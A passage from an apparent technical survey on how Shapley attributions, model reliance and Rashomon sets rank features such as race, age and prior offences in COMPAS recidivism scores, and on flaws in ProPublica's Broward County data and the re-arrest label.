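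Now suppose the data contain a second column identical to the first, and leave race out for now. In the conditional version, either column alone determines the score, so whichever comes first gets the full 0.60 and the other gets zero. Averaging over the two orders gives each column 0.30. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains that the symmetry axiom requires this equal split between equally informative features. The interventional version gives 0.60 to the column that the score uses and zero to the copy.

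With race included again, the conditional attributions are 0.283 for each priors column and 0.033 for race. Race gets credit only when it comes before both priors columns, which happens in a third of the orders, so its attribution is a third of 0.10. With one priors column it was 0.05, so adding a redundant column cut it by a third without changing anybody's score. With nine identical priors columns, it would fall to 0.01.

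Copying race has a similar effect. If the data include a neighbourhood column that matches race exactly, race and neighbourhood get 0.033 each. Kumar and colleagues use a case like this to show that two fairness audits of the same model can produce different numbers if they include different columns. Exact copies are rare in practice, but partial copies are more common. For example, some COMPAS studies include three counts of juvenile offences alongside the prior-offence count, and these probably overlap with it.

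The interventional version has a different weakness here. A model that used the copy instead of the original would make exactly the same predictions, but all 0.60 would move to the copy. The attribution depends on how the model is written, even when that doesn't change the prediction for any real person.

### Cohort Shapley on 5,278 defendants

Mase and colleagues call their method cohort Shapley. For each of the 5,278 Black and White defendants, they start with the whole sample and calculate the share of people with a medium or high score. They then reveal the defendant's features one at a time, keep only the people who match on all the features revealed so far, and recalculate the share. Each feature's attribution is the change in the share when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of the features. This is the conditional Shapley value with the recorded data as the population.

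Matching requires broad categories. Besides the three age bands, the researchers sorted priors into five bands: none, 1 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 10, and more than 10. With race, sex and charge degree, this makes 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 120 combinations, with an average of 44 defendants in each. Everyone with the same combination gets the same attributions, even if their scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off. The method can therefore explain why defendants of a certain kind often score high, but not why one of them scored higher than another.

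The average attributions for the score were:

| Feature | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.067 | −0.101 |
| Prior offences | +0.016 | −0.024 |
| Age | +0.012 | −0.018 |
| Charge degree | +0.003 | −0.004 |
| Sex | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Total | +0.098 | −0.148 |

By the efficiency axiom, each group's total is the difference between its average and the overall average. Black defendants were therefore 24.6 percentage points more likely than White defendants to have a medium or high score, and 16.8 of those points are attributed to race. The attribution to race was larger in magnitude for men than for women, averaging +0.072 for Black men and +0.045 for Black women, and −0.112 for White men and −0.065 for White women.

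Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, also used the additivity axiom to study the score's mistakes. They subtracted the score, coded as 0 or 1, from the re-arrest label, so the attribution for the difference is the attribution for re-arrest minus the one for the score. For race, this averages 0.032 − 0.067 = −0.035 among Black defendants, and they report +0.054 among White defendants. Relative to the average, Black defendants were re-arrested less often than their scores implied and White defendants more often. Both averages remained clearly different from zero when the researchers reweighted the sample at random 1,000 times. The size of these averages depends on the cut-off, because the calculation treats every medium score as a prediction of re-arrest.

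Mase and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They warned that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of some effects, and in 2023 they called the data "likely inadequate" for judging the tool's merits.

### Why these averages do not rank race above priors

The average attributions of +0.067 for race and +0.016 for priors do not rank the two features. Attributions for priors are positive for Black defendants with long records and tend to be negative for those with no record, so they largely cancel in the average. Attributions for race can't cancel because they have the same sign for every member of a group.

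The two-group example shows how misleading this can be. In the first group, half the people have +0.55 for priors and half have −0.45, which averages to +0.05. Race also averages +0.05, so the two features tie even though the score uses only priors. If we instead average the absolute values over the whole population, priors get 0.47 and race gets 0.05.

Averaging the attributions by race necessarily favours race. Once race is known, learning the other features raises the expected score for some members of a group and lowers it for others, and these changes average exactly zero across the group. Priors can therefore add to a group's average only in the orders where they come before race. To rank the features, we would need the typical size of individual people's attributions to priors, which the published averages don't give.

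The averages give some indication of how much of the racial gap the other features explain. In the example, priors account for the whole gap of 0.20 between the groups, and race gets half of it. In the COMPAS data, race gets about two thirds. The larger share suggests that the other four features leave part of the gap unexplained, which fits the positive race coefficient in ProPublica's regression. The comparison is rough because the one-half figure is exact only in the example. The broad age bands and missing questionnaire answers could also have raised race's share.

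### Should a feature the model ignores get zero?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that an input the score does not use should get a value of zero. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into a program. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations between the characteristics in the world. To measure the effect of one input, we should change it and leave the others as they are, which leads to the interventional version. In the two-group example, changing everyone's race entry would not change any score, so zero is the correct value for the effect of that input.

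Janzing and colleagues also use a copied column as their main illustration. Their function returns its first input, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and ignores its second input, which always equals the first. When both are 1, the conditional version gives the ignored input an attribution of 0.25. They consider this a flaw and object to attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately.

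They also ran simulations with linear models, in which the interventional attributions came much closer to the truth than the conditional ones. But they defined the truth as each weight times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly what the interventional version calculates for a linear model. The simulations therefore show that the software works, but they give no reason to prefer the interventional quantity to a different one.

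Sundararajan and Najmi worry in particular that a fairness auditor may wrongly believe a model is sensitive to a protected feature it ignores, because the conditional version can still give that feature a nonzero attribution. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, they found that the conditional version gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. An auditor would make the same mistake in the two-group example by taking the 0.05 to mean that the score uses race.

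Mase and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that if an unused feature always gets an attribution of zero, any algorithm without race as an input passes a test for racial bias, however much it relies on proxies for race. Their example is redlining, the use of associations such as the one between neighbourhood and race to discriminate without mentioning race.

A small change to the example strengthens the case for the conditional version. Suppose that the score ignores priors and equals 1 for everyone in a neighbourhood where all of the first group and none of the second live. The average score is 0.50. For someone in the first group, the interventional version gives neighbourhood 0.50 and race zero, while the conditional version gives each 0.25. The zero accurately describes the program, but it would not help someone looking for racial discrimination.

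The conditional version doesn't identify discrimination either. In the original example, race gets 0.05 whether the designers chose priors because they predict re-arrest or because they differ by race. Mase and colleagues accept that any bias their method detects needs further examination. They also point out in the 2023 article that telling a person to change a feature the model ignores would be bad advice.

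An auditor who knows each person's race can still detect a proxy when the interventional attribution to race is zero, by averaging the attributions to priors within each group. In the two-group example, these averages are +0.10 and −0.10. They differ by 0.20, which is the whole gap between the groups, so priors account for all of it. The conditional version splits the same gap equally between priors and race. The objection to interventional values therefore applies most strongly to auditors who look only at the attribution to race.

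Interventional Shapley values require a model that the auditor can run. Outsiders cannot run COMPAS, so they can compute these values only for a surrogate model, and a feature is guaranteed a value of zero only if the surrogate ignores it. Krishna and colleagues' surrogates included race as an input, so race had no such guarantee. Cohort Shapley needs no surrogate, which is its main advantage on these data.

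Researchers often describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. In the example, 0.60 and zero describe how the scoring rule uses each fact, while 0.55 and 0.05 describe what can be inferred from each fact about a person's likely score. Both pairs are useful, but it is a mistake to present one as the other.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that multiplies each prediction by how common people with those features are. This method guarantees that a feature gets zero credit only if neither the model nor the distribution of the data depends on it, so race could still get credit in the two-group example. The attributions also no longer add up to a difference in scores, which makes them harder to explain to a defendant.

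### People who do not exist

The interventional version mixes features from different people, and some of the mixtures are unrealistic. Mase and colleagues give the example of the youngest defendant's age combined with the largest number of prior arrests. The Broward County records contain nobody like that, so a surrogate trained on them must extrapolate, and the resulting prediction still affects the attributions of real people.

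Suppose that a third of defendants are young with short records, a third are older with short records and a third are older with long records. Nobody is young with a long record. Two models both give a score of 1 to older people with long records and 0 to everyone else in the population. They differ only for a young person with a long record, whom model A would score 1 and model B would score 0. For an older person with a long record, the attributions are:

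| Version | Record | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, model A | 0.67 | 0 |
| Interventional, model B | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Conditional, either model | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The models give the same score for any real defendant. Their interventional attributions differ only because they give different scores to a kind of person who isn't in the data. Dishonest developers could exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial people KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

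This objection applies to only some interventional results. In the two-group example, both groups include people with many priors and people with few, so the zero for race comes only from realistic mixtures. The objection does apply when the priors column is duplicated, because the interventional version then creates people whose two priors counts differ.

The conditional version avoids impossible combinations of features, but the data may contain too few people who match a given combination. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a person whose value for every feature is unique in the data. Whichever feature comes first then identifies the person and gets all the credit. Averaged over all orderings, every feature gets an equal share, regardless of what the model does. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data caused this. Exact ages in days could have a similar effect on the COMPAS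 data, so cohort Shapley needs to group ages into bands, which removes age differences within each band.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". One depends on the model's predictions for people who may not exist, and the other requires the analyst to model how all the features are related.

### Correlated features in recent work

Even modest correlations between features may be enough to make attribution methods rank them inaccurately. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino simulated data with 50,000 rows and 50 features whose true effects they had chosen. They trained four kinds of model and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods, repeating this 500 times. The rankings almost matched the true effects when the features were independent. With correlated features,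 whose median absolute correlation was only about 0.20, the typical rank correlation with the true effects fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative.

These results are better evidence about whether attributions are true to the data than about whether they are true to the model. Cickovic and Serafino compared the attributions with the effects they had used to generate the data. A trained model may split those effects differently between correlated features, so an attribution could describe the model correctly and still not match them. COMPAS studies also use far fewer features, usually five to eight.

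Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional SHAP very difficult to use at scale because the analyst has to estimate the joint distribution of all the features. This is less of an obstacle on the COMPAS data, because Mase and colleagues could compute their values exactly with five banded features. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring importance requires knowing what causes what.

They advise grouping related features and reporting one attribution per group. This works well for copied columns. If an analyst treats priors and their copies as a single feature, the conditional version again gives priors 0.55 and race 0.05, and the interventional version gives priors 0.60 and race zero whichever column the model uses. Grouping does not settle how much credit race should get. If race and priors were in the same group, both versions would give the pair 0.60, but the result would not show how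 much of that belonged to race.

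## Importance across many equally accurate models

Even with a single explanation method, the most important feature can change from one model to the next, because many models predict about equally well using different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Several research groups have since measured how much a feature's importance varies across all the good models, instead of reporting it for just one.

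### The Rashomon set and model reliance

A Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen kind that predicts almost as well as a reference model, usually the best one. If L(f) is the average error of model f, f* is the reference model and ε is the tolerance, the set is

all models f with L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(f*)

A tolerance of 0.05 therefore admits models with up to 5 percent more error than the reference model.

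To measure how much one model depends on a feature, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the feature's values among people and see how much worse the predictions become:

model reliance = error after shuffling / error before shuffling

A model that ignores the feature has a reliance of exactly 1, and a model whose error doubles has a reliance of 2.

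In a made-up example, 50 of 100 defendants have a new charge, 50 have a long record, and 50 were first arrested before age 18. One model predicts a new charge for everyone with a long record, and another predicts one for everyone first arrested before 18.

| Model uses | Mistakes | Reliance on long record | Reliance on early arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long record | 20 | 50/20 = 2.5 | 1 |
| Early first arrest | 21 | 1 | 50/21 = 2.4 |

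Shuffling the only feature that a model uses makes its predictions no better than chance, so the model makes about 50 mistakes. Both models belong to the Rashomon set at a tolerance of 5 percent. A researcher who trained only one of them could conclude either that a long record is essential or that it doesn't matter, depending on the model. Fisher and colleagues therefore report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature across the set.

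### How much the violent score could depend on race and sex

Fisher and colleagues applied this method to the COMPAS violent recidivism scores of 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants. They put five features into two groups, with race and sex in one and age, prior offences and felony charge in the other. They shuffled the features in each group together, so their results don't rank prior offences against age or separate race from sex.

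Their models were flexible kernel regressions, which predict a person's score from the person's similarity to each defendant in a reference set. They trained the reference model on 500 people, measured reliance on the other 2,873, and set the tolerance at about 10 percent.

| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Range over all good models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
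| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |
| Error after retraining without the features, as a multiple of the original | 0.94 | 1.87 |

The bootstrap interval comes from repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data. The last row measures something different from the others, because a retrained model can make up for a missing feature by using the remaining ones. The models retrained without race and sex predicted slightly better.

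The two ranges do not overlap, so every good model in this class relied more on age, priors and charge than on race and sex. For race and sex, the lower limit of 1.00 means that a model can predict the score well while ignoring both. The upper limit of 1.56 means that shuffling them would increase the error of any good model in the class by at most 56 percent.

To extend the result to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues assume that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. Under that assumption, if COMPAS's reliance were above 1.73, an interval this low would occur less than 5 percent of the time. They conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the COMPAS score, and possibly none.

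Outsiders can't check that assumption. In simulations with linear models, the intervals contained the true reliance often enough when the real relationship was moderately curved, but not when it was strongly curved. Most failures occurred because no good linear model had the right reliance. The kernel models are more flexible, but they use only five features, and the violent score also uses answers about work and education.

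It is also unclear what reliance means for COMPAS itself. The software reproduces its own scores with no error, so the denominator of the reliance ratio is zero and the ratio is undefined. The range is easier to defend as a statement about how well these five features can predict the score.

A reliance of 1.56 may also be less modest than it sounds. For a best-fitting linear model with squared error, reliance on a feature is

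1 + 2 × weight² × variance of the feature / error

A yes-or-no feature that splits people into equal halves has a variance of 0.25. For such a feature, a reliance of 1.09 corresponds to a gap between the halves of about 0.4 times the model's typical error, and a reliance of 1.56 to a gap of about 1.1 times. If the typical error were 2 points on the ten-point scale, the gaps would be 0.8 and 2.1 points. This is only a rough guide to Fisher and colleagues' models, which are not linear and combine race with sex. Still, differences at the upper limit could be large enough to matter to a defendant.

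### The trade between race and prior offences

A separate range for each feature doesn't show which combinations of importance are possible. For example, models might rely most on race only when their reliance on priors is near its lowest. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2020) record how much each good model relies on every feature and plot each model as a point. They call the set of points a variable importance cloud. If the cloud's edge slopes downwards between two features, a model that relies less on one must rely more on the other to stay accurate.

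Correlation between features can produce such a slope. In a linear model with race and priors as its only features, shuffling race raises the squared error by

2 × weight on race × covariance of race with (outcome − weight on priors × priors)

The contribution of priors is subtracted from the outcome, and only the remainder can be attributed to race. If race and priors are positively correlated, a larger weight on priors leaves less to attribute to race.

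One of Dong and Rudin's illustrations has two features with a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and of 0.4 and 0.5 with the outcome. If we call the features race and priors and give every variable a variance of 1, these three models are all within 5 percent of the lowest possible error:

| Weight on race | Weight on priors | Error | Reliance on race | Reliance on priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
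| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.720 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.753 | 1.29 | 1.20 |

The middle row shows the best model. The first model does not use race, while the last relies on race more than on priors.

Dong and Rudin fitted models to predict the re-arrest label for all 7,214 Broward County defendants with two years of follow-up. Their six features were yes-or-no variables, including whether the person was under 20, was Black, or had at least one prior offence. Among good logistic regressions, reliance on age ranged from 1 to about 1.05. Reliance also reached about 1.05 for race and about 1.13 for priors. For each of age, race, sex and priors, at least one good model did not rely on it at all, though very few had no reliance on priors.

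The models that relied most on priors relied less on race, though Dong and Rudin describe the slope of this trade-off as slight. They concluded that race tends to be important only when prior criminal history is not. That seems too strong, because the models with a reliance on race near 1.05 still had a reliance on priors between 1.025 and 1.075, so priors mattered about as much as race in those models.

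The paper presents the experiment as a response to ProPublica's claim about the COMPAS score, but its models predict re-arrest. The experiment shows that a model can predict re-arrest about as well without race, but it can't show whether this is also true of predicting the score, which is more closely associated with race than re-arrest is.

The low reliance on age also needs careful interpretation, because the age feature only separates people under 20 from everyone else. Reliance values are close to 1 for every feature partly because re-arrest is hard to predict. A model that already makes large errors has less room to get worse, so a reliance of 1.13 here is not comparable with the 2.78 that Fisher and colleagues found for the violent score.

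### Robert Cannon and James Rivelli

Model reliance describes a whole population. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) instead look for statements about one person's prediction that hold in every good model. They count a feature as raising the prediction only if it does so in all of these models, and they rank age above race only if all the models agree on that order and on the sign of both attributions. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves two features unranked when the models disagree about them.

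They tested this on two men featured in ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, using the general recidivism score from 1 to 10 as the target.

| | Robert Cannon | James Rivelli |
|---|---|---|
| Race | African-American | Caucasian |
| Age | 22 | 54 |
| Prior offences | 0 | 3 |
| Charge | Misdemeanour | Felony |
| COMPAS score | 6 | 3 |
| Score predicted by the best model | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Laberge and colleagues fitted kernel models with the same five features as Fisher and colleagues, plus two counts of juvenile offences. They explained the predictions using integrated gradients with Rivelli as the baseline, so the attributions add up to the 2.4-point difference between the two men's predictions. Sex gets an attribution of zero because it is the same for both.

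In the best model, Cannon's age and race both raised his predicted score compared with Rivelli's, while his lack of priors and lesser charge lowered it. The statement that race raised his score fails the test, because other models with at most 2 percent more error (including a penalty for complexity) gave race a negative attribution. In every good model, his age raised his score and was the most important feature. Two different kinds of kernel gave the same results.

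The finding about age fits the reconstruction of the age term, in which age alone puts Cannon about 1.3 raw-score points above Rivelli. Because the models disagree on the sign of race's effect, these data and models can't settle whether race raised or lowered the prediction, though it may still have had an effect. The models' typical error is 2.1 points, nearly as large as the difference they explain.

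### Thousands of trees and one random forest

For small decision trees, researchers can list the good models one by one. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person has more than three priors, and makes a prediction at the end of each branch. Even with ten features and four levels of questions, more than a trillion trees may be nearly as good as the best. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, November 2025) introduced a program that lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after the first hundred or the first million.

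They tested it on 30 datasets, including a COMPAS file with 6,907 people and 12 yes-or-no features. The target was probably the re-arrest label, which is usual for this version of the data. To measure importance, they removed one feature at a time, listed the best trees again and calculated how much worse the list had become. Having more than three priors was among the three most influential features.

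They then checked whether a short list of trees gives the same ranking as a long one. On 20 random resamples of the data, they compared the rankings from the single best tree and from the best 100 trees with the ranking from the best 10,000.

| COMPAS data | Best tree | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with the best 10,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Overlap of the five most important features | 0.6 | 0.8 |

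Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.42 means that about 71 percent of feature pairs are in the same order, and 0.88 means about 94 percent. Arslan and colleagues call the overlap measure a Jaccard index, but every value they report is a multiple of 0.2, which fits a simple share of the top five features. So the best tree probably shared three of its top five features with the long list, and the best 100 trees probably shared four.

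The single best tree therefore predicts the larger set's ranking poorly, while 100 trees predict it fairly well. The individual trees may still disagree with each other, because the method gives one ranking for a whole list of trees, and that ranking can be stable even if half of them rely on priors and half on age. Removing a feature also makes it look unimportant if another feature can replace it, much as duplicated features reduce each other's conditional Shapley values.

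Priors and age were almost equally important in a random forest that Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026) trained in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*. The forest predicted whether the COMPAS violent score was high or low, using the same five features as Fisher and colleagues and a sample of the same size, 3,373 people. A random forest averages many decision trees, and its standard importance measure adds up how much the trees' questions about each feature help to separate high scores from low ones. Priors got 202.5, age 196.6, race 40.1, charge 9.1 and sex 8.3.

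Priors rank first on the forest's importance measure, but by only 3 percent. In ProPublica's regression for the violent score, being under 25 raised the log-odds as much as about 23 prior offences. Both results can be right, because the regression coefficient compares two age bands, whereas the forest's measure adds up a feature's usefulness over everyone. The forest's measure can favour features with many distinct values, such as priors and age, over yes-or-no features, but Vuk and colleagues tried a corrected version and found little change.

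Vuk and colleagues did not calculate a Rashomon set, so their figures don't show how often other good forests would rank age first, but such a small margin is weak evidence for any ranking. The ranking also differs between people. The forest gave the same 84 percent chance of a high score to a 23-year-old Caucasian man with four priors and a 35-year-old African-American woman with thirteen, both charged with felonies. They attributed her result mainly to her long record, and his to a combination of his youth and priors.

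### Equally accurate models, different people

Good models can disagree about people as well as features. In the invented example, one model made 20 mistakes on the 100 defendants and the other made 21. Their predictions differ for exactly those defendants whom only one model gets wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how many there are. There could be as few as 1, if the mistakes almost coincide, or as many as 41, if they don't overlap at all.

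In a November post, Castillo (2026) described joint research showing that similarly accurate models can differ in their assessments of the same prison inmate's risk of reoffending. The proposed response is "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". Castillo does not name the data, so the finding should not be counted as evidence about COMPAS or Broward County.

If the rule means marking people as higher risk only when every good model does so, it would mark no one whom any of those models rated lower risk. Its false positive rate therefore could not be higher than any one model's, and it would miss at least as large a share of reoffenders.

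The choice among good models can also affect racial groups differently. Arslan and colleagues examined the ten million best trees for a COMPAS file with 6,172 people and compared the share of positive cases that each tree identified in two racial groups. Choosing the tree with the smallest gap between the groups reduced it from 7 to 2.5 percent and lowered accuracy by about 0.5 percent.

### What makes a range wide or narrow

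The ranges in these studies depend on decisions that the researchers made before calculating anything.

| Study | Target | Kind of model | Which models count as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | COMPAS violent score | Kernel regression | Up to about 10% more error |
| Dong and Rudin | Re-arrest label | Logistic regression and small trees | Tolerance not given for these data |
| Laberge and colleagues | COMPAS general score | Kernel regression | Up to 2% more error |
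| Arslan and colleagues | Probably the re-arrest label | Small trees | Best 100 or 10,000 trees |

The ranking of features can depend on the kind of model. Dong and Rudin found that priors were the most important feature in both of their model classes, but sex ranked last of the four features they compared in the logistic regressions and above age in the trees. The choice of model class can also limit the range of importance values. Fisher and colleagues' upper limit of 3.61 for age, priors and charge was the highest reliance of any model in their class, regardless of accuracy, because they had restricted how complex the models could be. They warn that COMPAS may rely on those features more than this limit suggests.

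If the error limit stays fixed, adding models to a class can only widen the range of importance values or leave it unchanged. But researchers usually set the limit relative to the best model's error. A richer class may contain a more accurate best model, which lowers the limit and excludes some models that used to qualify. Laberge and colleagues saw something like this with house prices, where the simplest of three model classes lost agreement fastest as they raised the tolerance.

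For linear and kernel models with squared error, Laberge and colleagues show that an attribution's range is centered on its value in the best model, with a width proportional to the square root of the tolerance (the extra error allowed). If they had used a 10 percent tolerance for Cannon and Rivelli instead of 2 percent, each range would have been about 2.2 times as wide.

In the linear example with race and priors, priors rank first in every model within about 2.5 percent of the lowest error. At wider tolerances, some good models rank race first, and from about 4.2 percent some do not use race at all. The data are the same in each case, so a claim that "all good models agree" means little unless the tolerance is given.

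There is no standard tolerance. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting how many statements hold across all the models at each tolerance, then choosing a point after which the number stops falling steeply. This keeps the explanations useful, but it doesn't show which models are plausible. Another reference point is sampling error, which makes a model's squared error uncertain by about 2.6 percent with 2,873 test cases and normally distributed errors. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise because the models tend to make similar mistakes, so even a 2 percent difference may be real.

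Laberge and colleagues chose a tolerance of 2 percent for the COMPAS data to show that competing explanations exist. The small tolerance makes their result for race more convincing, since the sign of race's attribution differs even among models very close to the best one. But it makes their finding that age ranks first less convincing, because attributions are more likely to agree across a narrow set of models. Repeating the comparison at 10 percent would show whether age still ranks first.

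## What the prior-offence count and the re-arrest label record

All the models in a Rashomon set learn from the same columns, so if a column miscounts something, thousands of equally accurate models can assign a feature similar importance and still mislead a reader about what that feature stands for. The two columns that matter most in the Broward County records are the prior-offence count and the re-arrest label, and neither measures offending directly. The prior-offence count ranks at or near the top in many of the attributions. Many models predict the re-arrest label, and some take it as an input.

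### What counts as a prior

ProPublica compiled criminal histories from around 80,000 records on the Broward County Clerk's Office website. It did not publish the code that turned the records into counts, so outsiders can't be sure whether one prior in its column is a charge, an arrest or a court case, or whether a dismissed charge counts. Rudin and colleagues made their own count of priors, and the COMPAS questionnaire contains a separate one.

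| | ProPublica's column | Rudin and colleagues' count | COMPAS questionnaire item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Not documented | Charges, except very minor ones | Arrests |
| Area covered | Broward County | Broward County | No limit stated |
| Juvenile offences | Three separate columns, perhaps also in the total | Included | Included |
| Offence that led to the assessment | Not documented | Left out | Left out |

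The size of an attribution depends on the unit used to count priors. The weight per prior was 0.269 in ProPublica's regression and 0.155 in the rerun by Rudin and colleagues. If the rerun's method counts about 1.7 priors for every one in ProPublica's data, a typical criminal record adds about the same amount to the log-odds in both regressions. That ratio is plausible because one arrest can lead to several charges, though the two samples also differ.

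The county limit is probably more serious. Criminal Justice Datasheets notes that the data include only local charges. A defendant with five arrests in Miami and none in Broward County could have zero priors in the data and five on the questionnaire. If that defendant's score is high, a surrogate model would have to attribute it to some other feature, such as age or race. Some defendants do have high scores with no recorded priors and a non-violent current charge, and missing criminal history is one possible reason.

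Some people in the data are matched to someone else's criminal history because some records had a wrong name or date of birth. ProPublica found incorrect matches in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 people in the two-year file would have a faulty match.

The age column is also inaccurate. Barenstein points out that ProPublica calculated age as of April 2016, when it collected the data, rather than at the time of the assessment. The assessments took place in 2013 and 2014, so the recorded ages are about one to three years too high. Someone assessed at 23 in early 2013 would appear as 26. If ProPublica based its age bands on this column, its "under 25" group leaves out many people who were under 25 when COMPAS scored them.

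### The error in the two-year file

ProPublica's criminal records end on 1 April 2016, so they cover the label's full two years only for people assessed by 1 April 2014. Barenstein found that ProPublica applied this cutoff to people with no new charge but not to people with one.

The file included anyone who had either two years of follow-up outside jail and prison or a new charge within two years. A person assessed in September 2014 could meet only the second condition, so they stayed in the file if they had a new charge in 2015 and dropped out if they had none.

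Under this rule, ProPublica included 998 extra people, all of them re-arrested. Barenstein removed them, which reduced the file from 7,214 people to 6,216 and the number with a new charge within two years from 3,251 to 2,253. ProPublica had therefore included 44 percent more re-arrested people than it should have.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
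| Positive predictive value | 61% | 52% |
| Share of low scorers with no new charge | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The false positive rate can't change, because it uses only people with no new charge and the mistake added none of them. The false negative rate hardly changes, because the extra people had much the same scores as the other re-arrested people. Slightly over 60 percent of each group had a medium or high score.

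ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates therefore still holds after the correction. The measure Northpointe preferred, the share of higher-scored defendants with a new charge, changes more. It falls from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for White defendants, so the gap between the groups grows from about four points to about six. Nearly half of all higher-scored defendants have no new charge. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the mistake, so the re-arrest rates in their replies are also too high.

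The corrected rate doesn't depend much on the exact cut-off. Moving it back to 15 January 2014, to allow for time in prison, gives 36.3 percent. A survival analysis, which can use people with shorter follow-up, gives 34 percent for the full set of 10,331 defendants.

The effect on attributions depends on the model. In a logistic regression that predicts re-arrest, adding more re-arrested people of the same kind changes only the constant, here by ln(3,251/2,253) = 0.37. The weights on age, priors and race should stay about the same. But the extra people differ slightly because ProPublica had followed them for only 15 to 24 months, so they include too many who reoffended quickly.

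A model with the assessment date as a feature would wrongly learn that assessment after 1 April 2014 makes re-arrest certain, because everyone in the file with a later date has a new charge. The model would look more accurate on test data from the same file. An attribution method would correctly show that the date was important to the model, but that importance would come entirely from ProPublica's selection rule.

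### From an offence to a re-arrest label

Even in a corrected file, the label would record arrests and charges, whereas the score is meant to predict offending. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists the ways in which arrests and offending can differ. For an offence to be recorded, the person must be free to commit it, and police must learn of it and make an arrest. ProPublica also left out traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court date.

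Differences in policing can affect both columns. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more priors and re-arrests for the same behaviour. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, warns that a gap between what researchers want to measure and what they observe is especially troublesome when it differs between groups.

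Bao and colleagues illustrate the point about priors with a remark by the legal scholar Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, about working as a public defender in New Orleans. By Mayson's account, three past arrests revealed little about a Black man there, because the police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things, but the same record for a White man suggested something serious. A model that gives each prior one fixed weight can't make this distinction.

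Charging also involves discretion. Some risk tools use the charges an officer enters at booking, before anyone has reviewed them. Researchers must also decide whether to count old offences, or conduct that is no longer a crime, and each decision changes the prior-offence count.

The re-arrest label depends on who is released, because a defendant in jail can't be arrested on the street. If judges released Black defendants only when they seemed especially safe, re-arrests among those released would understate the risk among all Black defendants. If judges were stricter with White defendants, re-arrests would understate the risk among White defendants instead. ProPublica subtracted time in custody from the follow-up period, which makes the periods more comparable but doesn't correct for which defendants were released.

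Bao and colleagues also object to the two-year period. COMPAS scored these people before trial, but many of their cases closed well within two years. In their view, a later arrest should lead to a new assessment and shouldn't be used to judge whether the first one was accurate. ProPublica chose two years because Northpointe's guide defines the recidivism score over that period, so the criticism applies to Northpointe's definition as much as to ProPublica's.

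### Do arrests overstate offending by Black people?

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) compared how often violent crimes known to the police led to an arrest when the offender was White and when the offender was Black. It used incident reports from 16 US states for 2007 to 2016, which often give an offender's race even when nobody is arrested. Both the size and the direction of the racial gap varied with the characteristics of the crime. Arrest rates also differed widely between places and types of offence.

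The reports leave out offences that the police never heard about, and part of any gap may reflect where people live. Fogliato and colleagues found that their regression results changed with the sample, and they doubted that the data could be used to correct risk scores. Still, a gap that changes direction is hard to reconcile with the assumption that every kind of arrest record exaggerates Black offending.

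The Sentencing Project's *One in Five* reaches a compatible conclusion from other evidence. Black Americans are 14 percent of the US population, but in 2019 they accounted for 36 percent of arrests for serious violent crimes and 30 percent of arrests for property crimes. Comparisons of arrest data with victim surveys and self-reports suggest that higher arrest rates among people of colour correspond to higher rates of offending for certain violent crimes and, to a lesser extent, for property crimes.

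Drug offences, by contrast, usually have no victim who calls the police, so the number of arrests depends heavily on where officers look. Bao and colleagues cite work by Lum and Isaac that compared police records of drug crime with survey data and raised this concern. The same reasoning applies to many minor offences that police discover during stops.

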